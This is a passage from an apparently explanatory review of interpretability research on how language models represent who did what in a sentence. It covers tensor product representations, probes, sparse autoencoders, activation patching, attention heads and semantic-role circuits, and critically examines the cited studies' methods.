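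McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the difficulty in terms of vectors. If a network represents a sentence by adding up one vector $e$ for each word, then

$$e(\text{tiger}) + e(\text{punched}) + e(\text{panther}) = e(\text{panther}) + e(\text{punched}) + e(\text{tiger}),$$

because addition ignores order. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A transformer can avoid it for a while, since each word has a token and a residual stream of its own. But the problem arises wherever a single vector has to describe the whole event, as at the full stop.

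### Tensor product representations

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) proposed a way for neural networks to represent structured objects, in reply to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that such networks were inadequate for the task. Most networks of the time that handled structured objects reserved a separate group of units for each position. For example, NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had seven groups of input units, one for each of seven neighbouring letters. Smolensky wanted to represent positions, like contents, as patterns across shared units.

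His method gives every word (the filler) a vector $f$ and every role a vector $r$. Their tensor product $f \otimes r$ contains every product of an entry of $f$ with an entry of $r$, and for two vectors it is simply the matrix $f r^{\top}$. The representation of the sentence is the sum over all its pairs:

$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}.$$

Here is an example with invented numbers that leaves out the verb:

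$$f_{\text{tiger}} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix}, \quad f_{\text{panther}} = \begin{bmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad r_{\text{subj}} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad r_{\text{obj}} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The plain sum of the two animals is $(4, 3)$ in either order. The tensor products give

$$T_{\text{tiger punched panther}} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

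$$T_{\text{panther punched tiger}} = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 3 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The first column is the plain sum, and the second column tells the sentences apart.

To find out which animal is the subject, we multiply $T$ by an unbinding vector $u_{\text{subj}}$, whose dot product is 1 with the subject's role vector and 0 with the object's. Here that vector is $(1, -1)$:

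$$\begin{bmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix} = f_{\text{tiger}}, \qquad \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 3 & 2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = f_{\text{panther}}.$$

The object's unbinding vector is $(0, 1)$, which picks out the second column. Multiplying by the role vector $r_{\text{subj}}$ itself does not work, because it returns the mixture $(4, 3)$ for both sentences.

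Unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, so two dimensions are enough for two roles. With more roles than dimensions, recovery is only approximate, though Smolensky shows that it degrades gradually.

The role vectors enter $T$ only in products with words. Swapping the animals therefore changes $T$ by

$$(f_{\text{tiger}} - f_{\text{panther}}) \otimes (r_{\text{subj}} - r_{\text{obj}}),$$

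which depends on the animals. For a wolf and a fox, the same swap would move the representation in another direction. A probe trained to tell which of the tiger and the panther is the subject could therefore fail on the wolf and the fox, even if the model used the same role vectors for all four.

### Fitting the equation to six models

Smolensky proposed a way to design networks. Whether trained networks end up with such representations is an empirical question, and Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested it by fitting the equation

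$$h \approx W\, \text{vec}\Big( \sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top} \Big) + b$$

to activations $h$. The operation vec strings the matrix out into one long vector, and $W$ and $b$ translate the result into the model's activation space. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and all the word and role vectors to minimise the squared error. The equation never receives the sentence as text, only a list of pairs such as (actor, subject), (see, verb) and (chef, object).

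Every sentence has the form "the actor will see the chef". The subject and object come from a list of 77 occupations, and the verb is "see", "help", "visit", "teach" or "call". Every combination appears once, giving $77 \times 5 \times 77 = 29{,}645$ sentences. The researchers fitted the equation on 80% of them and tested it on held-out sentences.

Zhang and McCoy studied three language models and three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. For the language models, $h$ was the last layer's activation at the full stop. The share of variance that the equation explained, $R^2$, was 0.90–0.94 for the embedding models and 0.64–0.74 for the language models. They suggest that the gap arises because the language models were not trained to summarise a sentence at its full stop.

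McCoy and colleagues used the same kind of equation to describe representations in seven language models, and edited those representations. In one case, they took the input "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and moved "clever" from the role of subject adjective to object adjective. The model then behaved as if it had received "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

### Probes, features and patches from one equation

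Zhang and McCoy's larger aim was to explain why several interpretability methods work on the same models. They derived a probe, an SAE and an activation patch from the fitted equation, without training any of them separately.

The probe and the SAE both start by inverting the equation. Given an activation $h$, an approximate inverse of $W$ recovers an estimate $\hat{T}$ of the matrix of bindings. The score for word $w$ in role $j$ is then

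$$s_{w,j} = f_w^{\top}\, \hat{T}\, u_j.$$

A probe for the subject computes this score for all 77 occupations and picks the occupation with the highest score. On ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, this constructed probe identified the subject in 89.6% of test sentences, compared with 99.3% for a probe trained in the usual way. The figures for the object were 91.5% and 96.5%. On EmbeddingGemma and a Qwen3 model, every constructed probe reached at least 98.3%.

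Applying ReLU to a single score $s_{w,j}$ gives an SAE feature, which should be active when, say, "chef" is the object. Zhang and McCoy compared an SAE made of such features with two that they trained. The top-k SAE, a common design, sets all but the $k$ largest activations to zero. The supervised SAE's training included labels for the words and positions in each sentence. The ground truth for all three was the list of word-position pairs, such as "actor as subject". Feature quality is the chance that a feature is more active on a random sentence with its pair than on one without it, so 50% is no better than guessing.

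| Model | $R^2$ of the equation | $R^2$ of the constructed SAE | Quality (%): top-k | Quality (%): supervised | Quality (%): constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.94 | 0.93 | 72.52 | 99.99 | 99.77 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.92 | 0.97 | 92.63 | 97.26 | 99.98 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 80.84 | 99.40 | 99.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.99 | 94.11 | 99.78 | 94.92 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 | 0.98 | 93.97 | 99.85 | 99.32 |
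| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 97.94 | 99.45 | 99.92 |

The constructed SAE reconstructs OLMo's activations far better than the equation it comes from, because it receives the activation itself and can adjust the strength of each feature to fit. The equation predicts the activation from only three words. The SAE's 0.98 is therefore not evidence that the equation fits OLMo well.

The top-k SAEs match the pairs less well than the supervised ones in every model. Zhang and McCoy expected this, since top-k training doesn't specify what the features should represent. The scoring also widens the gap because it averages over all of a top-k SAE's features, which number between 1,024 and 4,096. A sensible feature for several related occupations would lower the average, and a feature that is never active scores exactly 50%. The higher top-k scores for the language models may also partly reflect selection,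 because the researchers chose those SAEs for their feature quality but used other criteria for the embedding models.

Even the scores above 90% come from SAEs trained only on sentences from this template. An SAE trained on ordinary text might have no feature for "chef as object".

For activation patching, the researchers used prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should complete with "linguist". A second prompt had "actor" in place of "linguist". Instead of saving activations from both prompts, Zhang and McCoy calculated one activation from the other by adding the difference that the equation predicts:

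$$\Delta h = W\, \text{vec}\big( (f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}})\, r_{\text{subj}}^{\top} \big).$$

They fitted a separate equation for each layer and repeated the experiment at every layer and token. The effects of constructed and ordinary patches correlated at 0.9998 or higher in all three language models, and differed by an average of less than 0.0014 on the scale of restored behaviour.

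The agreement is very close, but the test is easier than it may seem. The constructed activation begins as a real one, so everything the two prompts have in common is correct from the start. The prediction would also be the same if the model had unrelated vectors for "linguist as subject" and "actor as subject", because $\Delta h$ would then be the difference between those vectors.

### Separate vectors or one for every pair

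A model could solve the binding problem without tensor products by having a separate feature for every word in every position. A plain sum of those features would distinguish the tiger and panther sentences. For Zhang and McCoy's sentences, the model would need 77 features for subjects, 77 for objects and 5 for verbs, or 159 in total. Under the binding account, it would need 82 word vectors and 3 role vectors, or 85 in total.

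The difference in the number of vectors needed grows with the vocabulary. If each of $n$ words can appear in each of $k$ roles, separate features require $n \times k$ vectors, while bindings require $n + k$. With 50,000 words and 10 roles, that is 500,000 vectors compared with 50,010. McCoy and colleagues consider it unlikely that language models learn an independent representation for every combination of word and role.

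For the small vocabulary, however, the binding account is no simpler than the list of pairs, even though it has 85 vectors rather than 159, because it also needs the matrix $W$. Zhang and McCoy gave the word vectors 128 dimensions for the embedding models and 256 for the language models, and the role vectors 4 dimensions throughout. $W$ therefore has at least $128 \times 4 = 512$ columns, each as long as an activation vector, whereas the list of pairs needs only 159 vectors of that length.

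These dimensions also limit what the fit can show. With 82 words in at least 128 dimensions and three roles in four dimensions, all the products $f_i \otimes r_i$ can be linearly independent. $W$ can then send each of the 159 pairs to any vector, so the equation can fit the activations just as well as 159 unrelated vectors could. A high $R^2$ is therefore evidence that an activation is roughly a sum of one contribution for each word in its position, but not that the contributions of "chef" as subject and as object are related.

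*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had shown that linear probes can read the board from its activations using 192 directions, one for each of 64 squares in each of three states (own piece, opponent's piece or empty). Lee and colleagues trained a tensor product probe with squares as roles and states as fillers. With 64 dimensions for the squares, the probe was only a rearrangement of the 192 directions. With 52 dimensions, it could no longer simply rearrange them, but it still read the board with 99% accuracy, using 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. A generic compression of the linear probes to the same size reached 85%.

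High probe accuracy alone does not show that activations have this structure, however. As a control, Lee and colleagues trained a tensor product probe on artificial activations, each a sum of random vectors, with an unrelated vector for every square in every state. This probe was also 99% accurate. OthelloGPT differed from the controls in the geometry of the square vectors. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were its neighbours on the board, considerably more than in the controls. Lee and colleagues suggest that some of the features SAEs find may be bindings of simpler parts, but they do not claim that the model itself represents the board as tensor products.

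Zhang and McCoy report no comparable control with random vectors, but they did test the equation on word-position pairs missing from the training sentences. They removed seven occupations from the subject position in those sentences and seven others from the object position. A list of separate pair vectors would have no entry for the missing pairs. The equation's average $R^2$ for the three embedding models was 0.95 on sentences containing at least one missing pair, compared with 0.97 on new sentences made of familiar pairs.

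This is the paper's best evidence for shared structure, because the equation had to predict what "professor" contributes as a subject from what it contributes as an object. Some of the success may come from a part of the word's meaning that is the same in both positions, which a plain sum of words would also capture. The researchers did not run this test on the language models' activations for these sentences.

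### Sentences that separate role from position

Every full sentence in Zhang and McCoy's data is active and has the same word order, so the subject is always both the first noun and the agent. We could rename the "subject" role "first noun" or "agent" without changing any of the numbers. The patching prompts do contain a passive clause, but the expected answer is still the first noun, subject and agent of the opening sentence. Zhang and McCoy chose a fixed structure to be confident of what information the activations contain, and they leave more varied sentences to future work.

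Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, varied role and position independently. Their sentences involve a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger, in four constructions, including active and passive. Each person appears equally often as agent and patient, and equally often first and second. The researchers trained linear probes on three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters to read the role of one of the two people.

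At the end of the sentence, the probes were right 97.5% to 98.9% of the time within a given pair of people. As with the tiger and the panther, no weighted sum of subject and voice would be enough, so the activations must contain some combination of the two. The single vector at the end of a sentence therefore distinguishes who did what as well as who came first.

The role was much harder to find in the part of the activation that is easiest to read as words. Dawlah and colleagues took a set of directions that each tend to make the model output a particular word, and kept only the part of the activation that 16 of these directions could represent. Accuracy fell to between 57% and 59%, slightly lower than with a random subspace of the same size. The rest of the activation still gave at least 94.9%. This fits the idea that word-like directions encode the participants but not who did what, although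 the difference from the random subspace is small.

The probes did not generalize to new pairs of people. When Dawlah and colleagues trained them on two pairs and tested them on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence was 28.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Smolensky's representation could explain why the probes failed to generalize, since swapping doctor and nurse moves $T$ in a different direction from swapping driver and passenger. It does not explain why they were so consistently wrong, because unrelated directions should produce accuracy near 50%. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the below-chance accuracy to how they set up the probes.

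At the token of the person in question, transfer accuracy was 59% to 64%, which is better than chance. These figures are stronger than they look, because in active and passive sentences the activations at the first noun cannot yet reflect its role, so even a perfect probe would be right only about 75% of the time. Some information about roles therefore seems to be common to different people. We would expect this if the model used shared role vectors, but also if it had a single direction for "agent".

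### Binding identifiers

Two things can also be bound together without tensor products. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that a model marks words that belong together with matching vectors, called binding identifiers. Suppose a text puts coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M. The model adds one pair of identifiers to its activations at "Box Z" and "coffee", and another pair at "Box M" and "stone". It can then answer a question about Box Z by retrieving the item whose identifier matches the box's.

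Simple addition is enough here because each identifier stays at the token of its own word. If the model added all the words and identifiers into one vector, there would be no way to tell from that vector which identifier belonged to which word. The two accounts may therefore describe different stages. The model may add identifiers to words while they are on separate tokens, and use something like a tensor product where one token summarises the event.

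Feng and Steinhardt found that the identifiers lie in a continuous space. Vectors between or beyond two working identifiers often work too, but the model confuses identifiers that are close together. They speculate that certain attention heads compare the identifiers, since a head's attention score is also a product of two vectors. If so, the binding view would still need heads to explain how the model uses a binding.

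An identifier links two words without specifying their relation. It could connect "tiger" to "punched", but it would not by itself show whether the tiger threw the punch or received it. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) argues that part of what looks like an abstract identifier is the order in which entities appear. It reports that a subspace of the activations mainly encodes whether an entity came first, second or third, and that changing an activation within that subspace changes which item the model connects to the entity. When each box in a text contains one item, the order and the identifier always agree, so such texts cannot be used to tell them apart.

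A left-to-right model has access to word order at the first noun, but not to the noun's role. To work out the role, it would have to combine the order with the verb's voice at a later token.

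## Do heads track agent and patient, or only subject and object?

Because the subject of an active sentence is usually its agent, a head that attends from verbs to their subjects is hard to distinguish from one that attends to agents. Most early work on heads and grammar used ordinary text, where the subject and the agent are mostly the same.

### Early work on BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a classifier that needs no training. A head's prediction for a given word is the other word it attends to most. They checked these predictions against the grammatical annotation of Wall Street Journal articles and compared the results with a baseline that always picks the word a fixed number of places away.

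| Relation | Best head (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Passive "was" and its verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| All relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

No head did well on grammar as a whole, but some followed a single relation closely. Together, these heads find much of what a model needs to work out roles, including the noun after "by", but that doesn't show that any head tracks roles. The scores don't show whether the best head for direct objects is linking verbs to their objects or to their patients.

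In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues looked for semantic roles directly, using FrameNet. This database of annotated sentences gives each type of event its own roles, such as buyer, seller and goods for a sale. In 473 short sentences, they measured how much attention each head put on the links between the word that names the event and the words that fill its roles. Two heads put the most attention on these links, with average weights of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both attend strongly from "agitated" to "he".

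Kovaleva and colleagues call this limited evidence, but it may be weaker than they suggest. They note that both heads exceed the 99th percentile of all heads, but with 144 heads the top one or two always will. The search also pooled all roles, so it could not distinguish agents from patients. When the researchers disabled either head by making it attend equally to every token, BERT lost no accuracy on standard language tasks. Those tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, may not depend much on roles.

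### Similar words, opposite roles

Denning and colleagues wrote sentences that separate semantic roles from grammatical ones. For their first experiment, they made four variants of each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author".

| Variant | Words | Voice | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer. | near-synonyms | active | same |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | same | passive | same |
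| The author saved the lawyer. | same | active | opposite |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer. | near-synonyms | passive | opposite |

They then measured the cosine similarity between the vector of each variant and that of the original in BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). In all four models, "The author saved the lawyer" was closer to the original than "The author was saved by the lawyer", even though the first sentence reverses who saved whom. People who rated the similarity of such pairs judged the passive version closer.

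This result reflects how much of the vector depends on roles, but it can't show that roles are missing. In all four models, "The author saved the lawyer" was also closer to the original than "The attorney rescued the writer", which has the same syntax and roles. Sharing the exact words evidently increases similarity a lot, and the passive adds "was" and "by". A vector could encode the roles perfectly and still produce this ranking if the roles made up a small part of it.

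Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) held the words constant in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They compared each of 2,233 sentences with two names, such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", with a logical formula for the event and with the same formula after swapping the names. On average, the sentence's vector was closer to the correct formula, even when the researchers shuffled the formula's parts. In BLOOM, arguably the weakest model they tested, the difference was close to chance. So at least in some models, a whole-sentence vector can reflect who did what once word overlap no longer masks it.

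### Could the classifier have found the roles?

Denning and colleagues' second experiment searched for roles in any part of the vector. Its 1,200 sentences use verbs with two objects, in 12 structures that include "The man gave the woman the milk", "The woman was given the milk by the man" and "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman". Each structure appears with the man as agent and with the woman as agent, in 50 sets of words. (Denning and colleagues call the person who gets the milk the patient. The usual term is recipient.)

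A linear classifier predicted whether the roles in two sentences from the same set were the same or opposite. It was trained on ten structures and tested on the other two, for all 66 ways of choosing those two. The test sentences therefore used grammar that did not appear in training, with nouns and verbs that did.

With hidden units (the entries of the sentence vector) as input, accuracy was mostly below 0.6. It was highest with layer 5 of GPT-2 (95% confidence interval 0.594 to 0.667), but that layer's accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which two structures were held out. With the attention weights of head 5 in BERT's layer 11 as input, accuracy was 0.79.

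The weak results for hidden units may come from the design of the classifier. Suppose a sentence vector encodes the roles perfectly in one number $r$, which is $+1$ if the man is the agent and $-1$ if the woman is. For hidden units, the classifier received the difference between two sentence vectors, so the only role information in its input would be $r_1 - r_2$.

| Agent of first sentence | Agent of second sentence | $r_1 - r_2$ | Roles |
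|---|---|---|---|
| man | man | 0 | same |
| woman | woman | 0 | same |
| man | woman | +2 | opposite |
| woman | man | −2 | opposite |

A linear classifier can place only one cutoff on this scale, and the pairs with the same roles lie between the two kinds of opposite pairs. A cutoff at $+1$ classifies three of the four rows correctly, and no cutoff does better. A standard support vector machine, the type of classifier used here, would not find that cutoff, because the two kinds of opposite pairs pull the weight on $r$ in opposite directions. The weight therefore settles at zero, and accuracy stays at 50%.

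This depends on the order of the two sentences. If the sentence with the man as agent came first in every opposite pair, the last row would disappear and a cutoff at $+1$ would always be right. Denning and colleagues don't state how they ordered the pairs, but their accuracies rule out some orders.

Take two structures, A and B, and suppose A always comes first. Any linear classifier adds a score $a$ for the first sentence to a score $b$ for the second, whether its input is the difference of two vectors or, as for the attention heads, both vectors joined end to end. With $m$ and $w$ for the man and the woman as agent,

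$$\underbrace{[a(A_m) + b(B_m)] + [a(A_w) + b(B_w)]}_{\text{same roles}} = \underbrace{[a(A_m) + b(B_w)] + [a(A_w) + b(B_m)]}_{\text{opposite roles}}.$$

The classifier can be right about at most three of the four pairs, whatever the vectors contain. If it were right about all four, both scores on one side would be above the cutoff and both on the other side below it, so the two sums could not be equal. If the order is random, the limit is still 75% on average. The head's 0.79 and GPT-2's 0.995 are both higher, so the order must have depended in some way on who the agent was.

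One way to get such an order is to list all the sentences with the man as agent before those with the woman as agent, and to keep that order within each pair. The classifier could then have reached 100%, and its weak results on hidden units would count as evidence against a role direction that is easy to read. But with this order, a classifier could also get 75% right by recognising only the structures, because a structure from further down the list would come first only in opposite pairs. Attention weights can reveal the structure too, so this shortcut could have helped the head.

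A probe that identifies the agent of one sentence at a time avoids both problems. Dawlah and colleagues used such probes, which did far better within a given pair of people. But their models were far larger than BERT and GPT-2 Small, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the probe.

### BERT's head 5 in layer 11

The better evidence that this head follows roles comes from its attention weights, which Denning and colleagues compared directly, without the classifier. The verb and the direct object (the milk) both attended more to the agent than to the patient, and patients attended more to agents than agents did to patients. These patterns held across most of the structures.

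A head that followed only the subject would not produce these results. The subject is the woman in "The woman was given the milk by the man" and the milk in "The milk was given to the woman by the man". The head must respond to something that "the man" has in common across these sentences. That could be agency, but in the published examples the agent is also always the person the milk comes from. Testing the head on "The woman received the milk from the man", an active sentence whose subject is not the giver, would show whether it follows the source of the milk.

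Denning and colleagues also compare the head's 0.79 with 0.703 for people, the share of participants who rated pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with opposite roles. The two numbers measure different things. The classifier was trained on 9,000 labelled pairs for each test, whereas the participants only rated how similar two sentences were, without being told to pay attention to roles.

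The result also cannot carry over unchanged to left-to-right models, because their heads cannot attend from a passive verb to an agent that comes after it. Denning and colleagues therefore limited the analysis to BERT.

Attention weights also show only where a head takes information from, not what information it takes or whether later layers use it. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019) found heads that follow particular grammatical relations, but warned that attention weights may reveal little about the syntax such models have learned. Denning and colleagues leave to future work how the head they studied affects the model's predictions.

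### GPT-2's subject head

A head can attend to the right noun in a model that makes poor use of roles. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, tested several models on sentences from experiments with people. One set of 120 pairs swaps two nouns before the verb:

- The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress served.
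- The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer served.

Waitresses serve customers more often than the reverse, so a model that uses roles should find "served" less likely in the second sentence. Lee, Nair and Feldman measured this with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the verb's probability:

$$\text{effect} = -\log_2 P(\text{served} \mid \text{implausible}) + \log_2 P(\text{served} \mid \text{plausible}).$$

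GPT-2 Small showed no sensitivity to the swap, but it was considerably more sensitive when the researchers replaced one of the nouns. Probes that used the activations at the verb to predict whether the verb was plausible did little better than chance. They did better in larger models, reaching about 70% in GPT-2 Medium and 80% to 90% in RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT.

Lee, Nair and Feldman then checked whether GPT-2 Small was confusing the two nouns. They picked head 2.9, which had the most attention from the verb to its subject, with an average weight of 0.52 across the sentences they tested. On the swapped pairs, it put 0.53 on the subject and 0.18 to 0.19 on the object, whether or not the sentence was plausible. They conclude that the model probably distinguishes the roles correctly but is worse at using them to judge the verb.

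The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Every clause in this attention test is active, so its subject is also its agent. In the example, the subject is also the word just before the verb. Head 2.9 could be finding the subject, or a nearby noun, without representing who acts. Another set of sentences in the study does separate subject from agent. The subject is the patient in "The hearty meal was devoured" and the agent in "The hearty meal was devouring". All the models distinguished these two easily, but the verb's ending also differs, and the published attention results don't include this set.

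### Reading the word "agent" from inside the model

Wu and colleagues looked for roles by reading intermediate states as words. Their method, the logit lens, takes the residual stream $h$ from a middle layer and multiplies it by the model's output matrix $O$, as if it came from the last layer:

$$p = \text{softmax}(O h).$$

This gives every word in the vocabulary a probability. Wu and colleagues applied it just before a name in sentences like "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" and compared the probabilities of "agent", "recipient" and "theme" (the thing sold). About as many sentences were active as passive, so word order alone could not predict the role.

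In Llama 3, "agent" nearly always had the highest probability, whatever the role of the upcoming name. The researchers therefore subtracted each role word's average probability at that layer. After this correction, the right word ranked highest for agents, recipients and themes. The same analysis did not work in Llama 2.

These states come before the name, so the experiment tests whether the model anticipates the role of the next word. The preceding words can make this easy. After "The cake was sold by", the next name is almost certainly the agent, and "to" often comes before a recipient. A model that had learned only what usually follows these words could produce some of the same pattern. Wu and colleagues left out names at the start of a sentence, which removes many of the easiest cases for a subject tracker but leaves cues like "by". They intervened on intermediate states in other tasks,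 but not here, because the words before a name usually allow only one role.

### What an intervention would have to show

To show that a head tracks agents, an experiment has to change the head's output and observe the answer to a question about the agent. Suppose each prompt consists of one of the tiger and panther sentences followed by "The animal that threw the punch was the". The experiment takes the head's output from the prompt that begins with "The tiger punched the panther" and patches it into another prompt, only at the tokens of the second sentence, which are the same in every prompt. The table gives the expected effect on the answer if the head carries only one kind of information.

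| First sentence of the patched prompt | What differs | Head carries subject | Head carries voice | Head carries agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panther punched the tiger. | subject, agent | shift | no shift | shift |
| The tiger was punched by the panther. | voice, agent | no shift | shift | shift |
| The panther was punched by the tiger. | subject, voice | shift | shift | no shift |

All three comparisons are needed to distinguish the possibilities. In the last row, the tiger is the agent in both prompts, so a subject or voice signal from the other prompt would push the model towards the wrong animal. The raw logit difference still works for this row, but the normalised effect doesn't, because it divides by the difference between the two prompts' scores, which should be close to zero.

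A head that only copies the answer would produce the same pattern as one that carries information about which animal is the agent. To separate them, the prompt that receives the patch could begin with "The panther punched the tiger" and ask which animal took the punch. The answer to both prompts would then be "tiger", so copying it would change nothing, but the information that the tiger was the agent should push the model towards "panther". The effects would also have to be larger than those of randomly chosen heads and hold for other animals and verbs.

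Neither BERT's head 5 nor GPT-2's head 2.9 appears to have been tested this way. In Zhang and McCoy's experiments, the position where patching had an effect moved from the subject to the last token in later layers, but patching whole activations can't identify the heads responsible. Searches for semantic-role circuits do intervene on models, but they rank many components at once.

Most interventions on single heads have tested grammar. An early example, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), reports no consistent pattern across sentence structures when the subject changes between singular and plural. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) patches heads in several languages, using prompts that differ in the subject pronoun and the verb form. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tests semantic roles, but in neurons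 rather than heads. Removing neurons associated with agents lowered performance on that role by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small and 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium.

### Forcing a head to attend to the wrong noun

The experiment that comes closest involves head 2.9. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads of GPT-2 Small, including this one, that earlier researchers had identified as attending from verbs to their subjects. They used sentence beginnings such as "The woman by the window is", where the next word could be "amused", which suits the woman, or "dusty", which suits the window. At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to "window".

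Let $P$ be the probability of "amused" when the choice is limited to these two words. Timkey and Linzen placed it on a scale between two simpler prompts, "The woman is" and "The window is":

$$\sigma = \frac{P_{\text{full sentence}} - P_{\text{window}}}{P_{\text{woman}} - P_{\text{window}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the model behaves as if the woman were the only noun, and a score of 0 means it behaves as if the window were. The average score was 0.94 in the normal model and 0.72 when all four heads were forced to attend to the wrong noun. If these heads determined which noun the model treats as the subject, the score should have fallen below 0.5.

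The researchers also compared the four heads with random sets of four others, by forcing each set to attend first to the subject and then to the wrong noun. On the scale above, the random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of simulations, too often to meet the researchers' 5% threshold. When they measured the change in the model's predictions for all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, which met the threshold. The subject heads may matter more than other heads, but the evidence is mixed.

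Nobody acts on anything in "The woman by the window is amused", so the experiment can't show whether head 2.9 tracks agents. It does show that a head's attention may reveal little about its influence. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the model may carry the same information about the subject, or that these heads mattered more earlier in training. If information about agents is also stored in several places, researchers would have to run the three comparisons on groups of heads as well as on single heads.

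## Are semantic roles held in a few components or spread across the model?

Testing heads one at a time can find semantic roles only if a few heads carry them. Two recent studies seem to disagree about how widely models spread role information. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) concludes that models encode roles in compact circuits, while *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* reports that role information becomes more distributed as models grow. The studies tested different roles on different tasks, and much of the disagreement comes from how they count components.

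### Circuits for eight roles

Aljaafari and colleagues used pairs of unfinished sentences that differ only in a preposition:

- "The courier delivered the package to the", where the next word should be "office" (the goal)
- "The courier delivered the package with the", where it should be "truck" (the instrument)

The researchers generated the pairs from templates and kept those for which the model's top prediction was right both times. They tested Pythia models with 14 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 1 billion. For each role, they scored the model's connections with EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of patching each one, and kept the 200 with the largest scores as the circuit. Pythia-1B has over 27,000 connections, by the same count that gives GPT-2 Small 32,491, so a circuit contains less than 1% of them.

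The published abstract states that 89–92% of the attribution lies within 28 nodes, where a node is a head, an MLP, the input or the output. The figures below are for Pythia-1B at the end of training and come from the 2025 preprint by Aljaafari and colleagues. The last two columns describe the preprint's diagrams of each circuit's strongest connections.

| Role | Share of the top 20 nodes (%) | Nodes in the diagram | Heads among them |
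|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | 90.6 | 22 | 6 |
| Instrument | 91.7 | 20 | 4 |
| Location | 89.7 | 20 | 4 |
| Time | 93.5 | 22 | 7 |
| Goal | 93.1 | 18 | 3 |
| Path | 88.9 | 18 | 2 |
| Source | 91.7 | 19 | 5 |
| Topic | 90.8 | 19 | 4 |

Agent and patient are not on the list. Both sentences in a pair have the same courier and package, so the experiment can't trace how the model identifies which one did the delivering.

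### What the 89–92% is a share of

A node's score is the sum of the absolute scores of its connections. If $s(e)$ is the score of connection $e$ and $C$ is the circuit, the share is

$$\text{mass}(v) = \sum_{e \in C,\; e \text{ touches } v} |s(e)|, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{\sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top } 20} \text{mass}(v)}{\sum_{v \in C} \text{mass}(v)}.$$

Both sums cover only the 200 connections that the researchers kept, so the share would be the same even if the other 27,000 had most of the model's total attribution. The share describes how unevenly the scores are distributed within the 200-connection circuit.

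Even there, the share is less impressive than it looks, because the circuits have fewer than 40 nodes. The top 20 would have over half of the total if all nodes scored the same, and 80% if there were 36 nodes whose scores fell in equal steps from highest to lowest. In Pythia-14M, which has 24 heads and 6 MLPs, the 15 to 18 nodes needed to reach 95% are about half of the model.

Node counts also don't show how large some nodes are. An MLP in Pythia-1B has 8,192 hidden neurons but counts as one node. Besides attention heads, the only nodes are the 16 MLPs, the input and the output. The circuit for Source has 14 nodes that aren't heads, so it includes at least 12 of the 16 MLPs. The circuits for the other roles also include at least 12. A circuit of about 20 nodes can therefore contain three quarters of the model's MLP neurons.

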